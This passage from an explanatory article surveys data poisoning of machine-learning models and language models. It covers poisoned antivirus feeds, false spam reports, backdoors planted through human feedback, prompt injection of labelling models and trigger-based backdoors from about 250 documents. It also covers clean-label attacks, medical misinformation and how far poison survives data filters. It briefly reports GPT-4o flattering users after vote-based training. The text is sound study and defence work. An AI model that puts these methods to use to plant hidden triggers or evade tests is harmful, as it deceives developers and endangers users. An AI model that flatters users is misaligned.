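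The victims could repair their systems without knowing who had sent the bad files. Microsoft taught its system to recognise altered clean files and stopped giving weight to a file merely because other companies had flagged it. Batchelder and Jia also wanted anyone who shared a file to state where it came from. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that his company had received about four waves of bad files a year for four years, until it introduced special filters and improved its detection.

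### A sudden surge in one label

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes another case involving VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a copy of the case in the separate AVID database, many samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and all had the same creation time. Somebody had used a code-rewriting program to produce many variants of a single file.

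*added VirusTotal case-study*, the entry's original text, reports that several antivirus companies labelled the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run. A model trained on them might learn to associate the ransomware with meaningless features of broken files. The original text goes further, stating that the variants poisoned the data that models use to identify this family. Neither version names an affected model or gives its error rate before and after, so the case is good evidence that somebody flooded the feed but weak evidence that any product got worse. McAfee's first clue was the number of samples with one label, which a developer can monitor before training a model.

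### Reports from users

Gmail users can report messages as spam, or mark them "not spam" if Gmail wrongly sent them to the spam folder. Both actions give Google free labels, but spammers can have Gmail accounts too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google anti-abuse researcher Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports they involved or whether any let more spam through.

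Bursztein advises developers to prevent a small group of users from supplying a large share of the training data. They can limit how many examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each further report from the same person. Suppose a spammer controls 50 accounts and reports 2,000 messages from each, or 100,000 in all. If the developer counts only 10 reports per account, 500 remain, and the spammer would need 10,000 accounts to reach 100,000 again. The attack becomes more expensive but remains possible, since, as Bursztein also notes, people routinely buy accounts on black markets.

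Before releasing a newly trained filter, developers can also run it and the old one on the same mail and compare the results. A large change in how the new filter classifies one sender's messages would be worth investigating even if its overall score looked normal.

Some people use false reports to hurt others. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it. He has seen attackers promote innocent people's content to cover their own tracks or to get those people punished. Likewise, if a developer finds that a batch of false labels helps one company, that company may not have supplied them.

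### Judgements of a chatbot's replies

Chatbot developers use people's choices between two replies to train a reward model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. A dishonest choice is harder to spot than a wrong label on an invoice, because there is often no single right answer and honest annotators disagree a good deal.

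Rando and Tramèr tested what a malicious annotator could do in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). In their scenario, the annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The annotator aims to create a backdoor triggered by the secret word, so that the finished chatbot refuses dangerous requests as usual but complies when a request contains the word.

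Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful reply from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present. The chatbot was harder to corrupt, partly because it learned the annotators' preferences largely through the reward model's scores. The backdoor carried over to the chatbot only when the researchers poisoned about 5 per cent of the comparisons or more, which would be at least 5,000 in a set of 100,000. One annotator among hundreds would be unlikely to judge that many, but a group might, and an intruder who could edit the stored answers could certainly change that many.

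A later experiment didn't require the attacker to be an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues studied a user who can only write requests and vote on the replies. This user gets the model to sometimes give a false answer, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. Models trained on these votes became more likely to give the false answer to ordinary requests from other people. The researchers used this method to teach models invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits.

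The experiment shows that votes can carry detailed information into a model, even though each vote is only a thumb up or down. It doesn't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot, whose developer may collect votes from millions of people and discard suspicious ones.

Votes do affect commercial models, however. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed. It didn't suggest that anyone had manipulated the votes, and users may simply have upvoted replies that pleased them.

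### Labels written by another model

The spam-filter company could also have had a model label its 10,000 emails. Antivirus companies were already doing something similar when they copied the verdicts of each other's automatic scanners. An attacker can corrupt such a label by writing an example that the model mislabels. A spammer might hide an instruction in an email for any model processing it to answer "legitimate". NCSC lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the attacks on models already in use. When the model is producing training data, its wrong answer also becomes a label used to train the next model.

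Majority voting helps much less with a labelling model than with people. Suppose a model mislabels 10 per cent of 10,000 emails and repeats the same mistakes each time. A majority vote over three rounds would still leave 1,000 wrong labels, while three independent annotators with the same error rate would leave about 280. Using three different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

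A supplier's annotators may use a chatbot to label data without the developer knowing. If three annotators each paste their emails into the same chatbot to save time, the three labels the developer paid for all reflect the chatbot's opinion.

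## How far does poisoned data lower a model's performance?

The supplier's worker let fake invoices through by relabelling 180 emails, but he couldn't have ruined the whole filter that way. Spam about invoices made up only 3 per cent of the mail, so even if the filter had missed all of it, accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points. To make the whole filter fail, an attacker has to choose examples that also change how it classifies other mail.

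The damage from this kind of attack, called availability poisoning, depends on much more than the share of the data that is poisoned. In one experiment, a spam filter became useless when hostile emails made up 1 per cent of its training data. In another, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits from a training set with 100 random labels for every correct one.

### Two problems, one inside the other

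*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes availability poisoning as a game. The attacker adds examples to a clean training set, and the developer trains a model on the combined data. The attacker's goal is to make that model perform as badly as possible on new inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| C | The clean training set, with n examples | 8,000 correctly labelled emails |
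| P | The examples the attacker adds | 80 hostile emails |
| ε | The largest P allowed, as a share of n | 80 / 8,000 = 0.01 |
| x, y | An input and its label | An email, and "spam" or "legitimate" |
| θ | The values that training adjusts | The weight of each word |
| ℓ(θ; x, y) | The loss, a number that grows as the model's answer to x gets worse | High if the filter is sure that a spam email is legitimate |
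| L(θ) | The average loss on new inputs | How badly the filter does on next month's mail |

The developer and the attacker then have different problems to solve:

- **Developer:** find the θ with the smallest total loss, Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), over all the examples in C and P. Call the result θ̂(P), because it depends on what the attacker added.
- **Attacker:** among all sets P of at most εn examples, find the one with the largest L(θ̂(P)).

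Mathematicians call the search for the most damaging poisoned data a bilevel problem, because the attacker's calculation contains the developer's. To judge a poisoned example, the attacker has to work out which model the developer would end up with after training on it. Researchers usually can't solve this problem exactly, so they use approximate methods that find strong attacks but not necessarily the strongest. A better attack might therefore do more damage than they measure.

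Researchers also tend to assume that the attacker knows the training data and the training method. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) admit in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker generally won't know all the data, but could develop the attack on similar data. The assumption is more realistic when the attacker is the supplier, who knows what the developer bought.

### An example with two averages

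Suppose each input is a single number and there are two classes of equal size. Both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the lower class averages −1 and the upper class averages +1. The developer has 1,000 training examples with each label, calculates the mean of each group, and assigns every new input to the class with the nearer mean.

With clean data, the boundary is at 0, halfway between the means. About 15.9 per cent of each class falls on the wrong side, so accuracy is 84.1 per cent. The table gives accuracy on clean new inputs after different kinds of tampering. In the last five rows, 30 of the 1,000 examples labelled "lower" are fakes, all at the same position.

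| Training data | Mean of "lower" | Mean of "upper" | Boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 3% of labels flipped at random in both classes | −0.94 | +0.94 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 30 fakes at +4 | −0.85 | +1.00 | 0.08 | 84.1% |
| 30 fakes at +20 | −0.37 | +1.00 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
| 30 fakes at +65 | +0.98 | +1.00 | 0.99 | 74.0% |
| 30 fakes at +67 | +1.04 | +1.00 | 1.02 | 26.5% |
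| 30 fakes at +100 | +2.03 | +1.00 | 1.52 | 35.1% |

Random flips do no harm here because they move both means towards the middle by the same amount, which leaves the boundary where it was. The fakes move only the mean of the "lower" group. At +100, they change it from −1 to 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 100 = 2.03. This is above the mean of the "upper" group, so the model now labels low numbers "upper" and high numbers "lower".

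The reversal happens when the fakes pass about +66, so accuracy drops from 74 to 26.5 per cent between +65 and +67. Moving the fakes farther out helps the developer a little, because the boundary also moves up and the model ends up labelling nearly everything "upper", which is right half the time.

The shift in the mean is roughly the share of fakes multiplied by their distance from the class, so limiting the distance limits the damage. If the developer rejects any number beyond +4, the attacker needs about 400 fakes among the 1,000 examples to reverse the means, compared with 20 if the fakes can be placed at +100. Using the median, the middle value of each group, instead of the mean would also limit the damage. Thirty fakes move the median of the lower class by only about 0.04, however far away they are.

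Genuine examples with false labels do little damage in this model for the same reason. If the attacker relabels the 30 highest numbers in the upper class as "lower", accuracy is still 84.1 per cent, because even those numbers average only about 3.3.

### A spam filter and 101 hostile emails

A word is either in an email or not, so an email contains nothing like a number at +100. A filter that counts words can still fail badly, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their training set contained 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the American energy company Enron.

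The attack emails were long lists of words used in ordinary mail. The researchers correctly labelled these emails "spam", so a developer who checked every label would have found nothing wrong. The poison worked because it associated ordinary words with spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). Before an adjustment for rare words, the score is the share of spam emails that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate emails. Suppose "agenda" appears in 40 of 5,000 legitimate emails, or 0.8 per cent, and in none of 5,000 spam emails, so its score is 0. If 101 attack emails containing the word are then added to the spam, it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or 1.98 per cent, and its score rises to 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.8) = 0.71. A word that appears in 80 per cent of both kinds of mail would stay at 0.50. The attack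 works because most words are rare, so a hundred extra appearances can outweigh what the filter had learned about them.

An attack of 101 emails, using a word list drawn from Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups, made the spam filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The attack had little effect on how the filter treated spam, so overall accuracy would fall by about 18 percentage points if half the mail were legitimate. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would have no reason to keep using the filter.

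The 1 per cent figure understates the amount of poison, however, because it counts messages rather than text. Each attack email was very long because the Usenet list had 90,000 words. With 204 attack emails, or 2 per cent of the messages, the attack contained about 6.4 times as much text as the original training set, so roughly 86 per cent of the combined text was poisoned. A limit on the length of training emails would have stopped this version, although the researchers thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

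They also tried to repair the filter by resetting the score thresholds for classifying an email as spam or legitimate. The filter then classified most legitimate mail correctly, but it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the messages. Rejecting training emails that lowered accuracy in a trial run worked much better against this attack.

### One altered picture in a hundred

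Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes with as wide a gap as possible on each side. Only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, so one badly placed example can move it a lot.

The researchers trained these classifiers to tell two handwritten digits apart: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images. They copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then changed its pixels in small steps. At each step they calculated which change would most increase the loss on 500 separate images. In the runs they present in detail, a single altered image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

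Each run began with an ordinary label flip. Altering the image as well did much more harm. In the 7-against-1 task, the foot of the 7 gradually straightened until the digit looked more like a 1, which would also make the false label harder for a human checker to notice.

When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned images and repeated the experiment with different samples, the average error rose steadily, but individual results varied a great deal. They attributed the variation to the small datasets. One image in 100 is also an unusually large share for a single example. As with the two averages, they had to limit how far the poisoned example could move from the rest, because for the simplest type of support vector machine the loss kept growing with distance.

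### Throwing out the outliers

If distant examples do the most harm, one defence is to discard any example too far from the centre of its class. Steinhardt and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could still do, whatever examples the attacker chose.

They replaced the bilevel problem with an easier one by measuring loss on the training data, including the poison, instead of on new inputs. Loss is never negative, so adding the poisoned examples to the total can only make the damage look larger. The attacker then tries to raise the same loss that the developer tries to lower. A program can alternate between the two by finding the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, adjusting the model, and repeating.

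The calculation finds examples that make up an attack. It also gives an approximate upper limit, which the researchers call a certificate, on the damage from any attack that gets past the filter. The limit holds only if the training data resembles the new inputs and the filter doesn't discard too much useful clean data.

They tested support vector machines on two sets of pictures and on film reviews from IMDB, which the model classified as favourable or unfavourable. In one version of the defence, the filter used the true centre of each class, which no real developer knows. In the other, it estimated the centres from the poisoned data. The amounts of poison below are relative to the clean data, so adding 30 per cent means about 23 per cent of the final training set is poisoned.

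| Task | Centres used by the filter | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Film reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified limits were 7 per cent error for the digits and 10 per cent for the dogs and fish, so even an attack that nobody has thought of should do little harm. The film reviews were far more vulnerable because they contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker could combine many of these words in a fake review that stayed within the permitted distance and still misled the model. Limiting the distance solved the problem when each input was a single number,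 but it is much less useful when each input has tens of thousands of numbers.

The filter with estimated centres failed because an attacker can poison the filter together with the model. In the example of the two averages, thirty fakes at +100 moved the mean of the lower class from −1 to about +2, and a filter that measured distance from that mean would discard genuine examples more readily than it should. This took a lot of poison, though, and at 5 per cent or less the researchers could still certify that the picture classifiers were safe.

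Steinhardt and colleagues also tried adding copies of genuine examples with the opposite label, but this had little effect in any of their tests with the true centres. Their certificates don't cover neural networks, the models behind today's image recognition and chatbots, because the mathematics requires a simpler kind of loss.

### Random errors mostly cancel out

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took standard sets of labelled pictures, added copies of the pictures with randomly drawn labels, and tested the trained networks on pictures with correct labels.

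| Pictures | Random labels added per correct one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten handwritten digits | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet, a large set of everyday subjects | 5 | over 70%, counting an answer as right if it is among the network's top five |

If a picture of a 7 has one correct label and 100 random ones, "7" will appear about 11 times, because some random labels are right by chance, and each other digit will appear about 10 times. During training, the wrong labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up over thousands of pictures.

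This works only if the network has enough correct labels, and the number it needs grows with the noise. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones. They found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining incorrect ones, so the results don't mean that a developer could replace 99 per cent of a dataset's labels with random ones and notice no difference.

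Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong answers. The network still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin. An attacker could try to remove that margin. If every 101 labels for a 7 include 11 that say "7" and 10 that say "1", changing one "7" to "1" makes "1" the most common answer. The same number of changes spread randomly over the other digits would have much less effect. The researchers stress that they studied only errors not made by an adversary, so a supplier can't cite their results as evidence that deliberate mislabelling would be harmless.

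### Wrong answers in language-model training

These experiments are between nine and eighteen years old, and most of the models were tiny by current standards. Recent work on language models has focused on the later stages of training, when developers use smaller sets of questions and answers that they often buy from outside suppliers.

In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, and varied the share of correct answers from 10 to 90 per cent. They report that models did substantially better and more reliably once at least 50 per cent of the examples were correct. Most still did worse than GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which gave acceptable answers to between 96 and 100 per cent of the questions.

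The study is inconsistent about smaller amounts, though. According to the summary, 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data "dramatically" lowers performance, but in the results the effect of the same amount is insignificant. Another model also wrote the test questions, only 100 per subject, and marked the answers. The study is reasonable evidence that mostly incorrect data does serious harm, but poor evidence about the effect of 10 per cent incorrect data.

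Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, made the errors more systematically. They took worked solutions to school maths problems, inserted mistakes such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through to the end. They then fine-tuned a small language model on 361 versions of the dataset. Average accuracy fell steadily, from 43.6 per cent with clean solutions to 13.8 per cent when every solution was corrupt. (A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.)

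Examples with correct working and a wrong final answer did the most damage, while those with faulty working and the right answer did the least. The worst version of the dataset lowered accuracy by 43.57 points, leaving the model able to solve almost none of the problems.

The researchers then trained every model again, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that match the stored answer. The stored answers were all correct. Average accuracy recovered to about 60 per cent at every level of corruption, never more than half a percentage point below that of the models first trained on clean solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that even the corrupt solutions had taught the models how to lay out an answer, and that the models learned the reasoning in the second round.

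A developer who tested only the finished model would have found almost no trace of the corruption. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of problem, and the recovery depended on clean answers in the second round.

#### When the stored answers are wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) corrupted the stored answers instead. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn maths nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one such claim and found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to match the same answer written in a different format.

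They removed these and trained a maths model with 7 billion adjustable values on what was left. Accuracy fell by 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the stored answers were wrong and by 9.8 per cent when all of them were. This decline is gradual, but the model could already do a good deal of maths before this training. With only wrong answers, it did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the right format, so the training had taught it little or nothing about reasoning.

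Most of these wrong answers were mistakes that the same kind of model had made. When the researchers used random numbers as the stored answers instead, the trained model did between 6.7 and 27.8 per cent worse than before training. Random errors did more damage here than the model-made mistakes, the opposite of what the older image experiments might suggest. There was no surplus of correct answers for the model to learn from.

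The model's average reward during training was 149 per cent higher with its own wrong answers than with clean data, because it could easily reproduce those answers. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the corrupted run was going better.

Zhu and Kang also tested accidental human errors. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Ordinary label noise in a respected dataset can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a fairly heavy poisoning attack.

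#### Slower learning or worse learning

Researchers disagree about whether wrong rewards lower a model's final performance or only delay it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on the checker. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplified account p changes over time at the rate

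dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If a set of software tests accepts 90 per cent of correct programs and 30 per cent of faulty ones, J is 0.6 and the model improves. If somebody changes the tests so that they accept 40 per cent of correct programs and 50 per cent of faulty ones, J is −0.1 and the model gets worse the longer it trains.

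As long as J is above zero, the equation predicts that the model will eventually do as well as it would have with a perfect checker, but will take longer. Late in training, doubling the training time cuts the remaining errors to about a quarter with a perfect checker, but only to half if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers. A developer who stops after a fixed period would therefore still see a lower score. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs with artificially unreliable rewards. As they had predicted, it improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

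Zhu and Kang found a lasting loss even when half the stored answers were right. The difference from the Python experiment probably comes from the type of error. The Python checker made random mistakes, so a correct program that it rejected once might pass the next time. When a stored answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question every time and accepts some incorrect ones. J is therefore negative for that question, even if it is positive on average across the dataset. False labels from a supplier normally cause this second type of error.

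The same distinction matters for attempts to correct the rewards mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two corrections based on estimates of how often the checker is wrong, and reported that both improved reasoning. Zhu and Kang tested one of them, along with several other methods meant to improve training, on data with half the stored answers wrong. None did noticeably better than the standard method, and all were more than 3 per cent below training on clean data.

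#### The poison rate and the damage now

In language models, measured overall performance mostly falls gradually as wrong answers increase, and later training on clean data can almost erase the drop. But these experiments used typical mistakes, random numbers or an unreliable checker. Unlike Biggio and colleagues, who worked with a single picture, none of the researchers searched for the wrong answers that would do the most harm. A developer can therefore learn more from these results about a careless supplier than about a skilled attacker.

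There is some evidence that deliberate poisoning has a steeper effect at low rates. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, summarise PoisonBench, an earlier set of tests on false preferences between a chatbot's replies. The effect was log-linear, so raising the poison rate from 1 to 2 per cent adds about as much as raising it from 5 to 10 per cent. But PoisonBench measured particular changes that the attacker wanted, such as mentions of a brand, and a model can change in that way without doing worse overall.

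A developer may be unable to detect a real fall in accuracy. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 per cent after making one stored answer in ten wrong, which is a lot of bad data. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by that much.

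## When does poisoning leave measured performance unchanged?

A developer can easily overlook a 1.5 per cent fall in performance, but some poisoning causes no fall at all. In a backdoor or targeted attack, the model learns to give wrong answers in situations that ordinary tests rarely or never include, and it learns everything else much as it would have without the poisoning.

The effect of such an attack on a test score has two parts. Let q be the share of test cases that the attacker is aiming at, d the loss of accuracy on those cases, and c the loss on all the others. Then:

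drop = q × d + (1 − q) × c

The spammer has four messages among the 2,000 test emails, so q is 0.002 and the first part can't exceed 0.2 percentage points. With a backdoor, q is zero if no test email contains the trigger, so the score can reflect only c, the accidental damage to performance on other emails.

### An extra rule in the spam filter

Suppose the filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email:

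score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₜxₜ

Here x₁ is 1 if the email contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. The starting value b is the same for every email, and a total above zero means "spam". The last term is for the trigger, an odd phrase that nobody would write by chance.

The supplier's worker adds the phrase to 40 spam emails among the 8,000 training emails and labels them "legitimate". Training tends to give the phrase a large negative weight, because this fits all 40 labels and does no harm elsewhere. In an email without the phrase, xₜ is 0, so the new term adds nothing to the score. Lowering the weights of words such as "prize" could also fit the 40 labels, but the filter would then misclassify many spam emails whose labels are correct.

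The other weights may still move a little. SpamBayes scored each word separately, and in a filter like it the 40 emails would affect the score of every word they contain. If "prize" appears in 500 spam emails and 20 of those are among the 40, the share labelled spam falls from 100 to 96 per cent. The word remains strong evidence of spam, so c is close to zero. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable values, so it has ample capacity to learn one more rule.

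The company's test set could even hide the backdoor, because it came from the same supplier. Some of its emails might also contain the trigger and be labelled "legitimate". The filter would let these through, and the test would count each one as a correct answer.

*BadNets* (2017) showed that an outside company hired to train a neural network could deliver one that had state-of-the-art accuracy on the developer's training and validation pictures but behaved badly on inputs the company had chosen. In the paper's example, a classifier for American street signs identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

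A company that runs the whole training process has more control than one that supplies only data, but the developer's test has the same weakness in both cases because none of its pictures shows the sticker.

### Poison with correct labels

A developer who checked the 40 emails by hand would see that every label was wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because the attacker supplies examples whose labels a human checker would agree with.

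An image classifier can be split into two parts. The first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the picture contains. The second uses those numbers to draw boundaries between classes. An attacker may want the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. To do this, the attacker can slightly alter a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the fish photograph. The checker correctly labels the altered picture "dog". Training then moves the boundary to put that picture among the dogs, and the fish photograph ends up on the dog side too because its features are so similar.

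*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that one such picture could control the classifier's answer when the developer used transfer learning, which reuses a network already trained for another purpose. When the developer trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 pictures, because the features also change during training and the network can learn to tell the altered dog from the fish. Neither version lowered the classifier's overall performance.

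*MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from scratch. Its method approximately solves the same bilevel problem that an availability attacker faces, but the goal is to change the answer for one picture rather than raise the average loss. If that picture were in a test set of 10,000, the wrong answer would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

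Language models learn from far more data than image classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a few poisoned documents could still affect them. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion adjustable values. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per value, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion values, received about 10 or 40 tokens per value.

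The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then gibberish. They meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are hard to predict. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

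perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on the poison rate, the attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to poison the largest model.

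Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout training. To look for damage to other abilities, the researchers used a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They compared it with the original model on eight standard tests. The poisoned model did slightly better on four, slightly worse on three and the same on one. The largest change was a fall of one percentage point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Rerunning that test on the original model made a larger difference, giving a score 1.5 points higher than the published one.

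In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When the researchers planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

#### What more clean training does

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. In another experiment, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

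They also trained models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for chatbot safety training. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 such examples, its backdoor worked less than 30 per cent of the time, and similar training nearly removed the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly discouraged the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have such suitable examples.

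Souly and colleagues don't claim that 250 documents would be enough for models with more than 13 billion parameters, or that their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the later training stages. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, adds that the result may not apply to more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. Anthropic also thinks getting documents into the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough of them.

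### Medical misinformation without a trigger

A test can miss poisoning even when there is no secret trigger, if too few of its questions cover the subject the attacker chose. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 fake articles made up 0.001 per cent of the text, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent.

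The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same. In a medical exam of 1,000 questions, perhaps ten would be about vaccines. If the poison made the model get two more of those wrong, the score would fall by 0.2 percentage points. A model that answers an exam question correctly may also still write something dangerous when a patient asks about the same subject in different words.

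The rise in harmful content was also small. If the 4.8 per cent is a relative increase, 100 harmful answers would become about 105, and nobody would notice that by reading a few dozen. But small changes can matter if many patients rely on the answers. The team also developed a program that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content, so the harm was detectable, but the standard tests didn't measure it.

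The team poisoned a public dataset, but some accounts exaggerate what the experiment covered. An article from NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, says they injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4. They can't have done this literally, because outsiders have no access to the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that standard tests can't distinguish poisoned medical models from sound ones, and that hospitals may mistake the damage for an attack on a model already in use. The review cites the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

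An average can also hide harm to one group of users. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on data that included prompts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect of American English, paired with toxic replies. When these pairs made up 1 per cent of the data, the smaller model's replies to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little. Suppose 5 per cent of a developer's test prompts were in the dialect, and the share of toxic replies to them rose by 20 percentage points. The overall share would rise by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so the developer would have to measure replies to the dialect prompts separately to see the problem.

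### Does the poison get through the filters?

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but an outsider's text would first have to get past the developer's filters. Developers of language models discard most of what they collect from the web, remove duplicates, and may have another model rewrite the rest.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted under a web page would survive the preparation of training data. The researchers replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of Common Crawl pages, then ran the pages through the software that prepared the training data for a recent open language model. The last column shows what would be left if an attacker tried 100,000 random pages.

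| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes an English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

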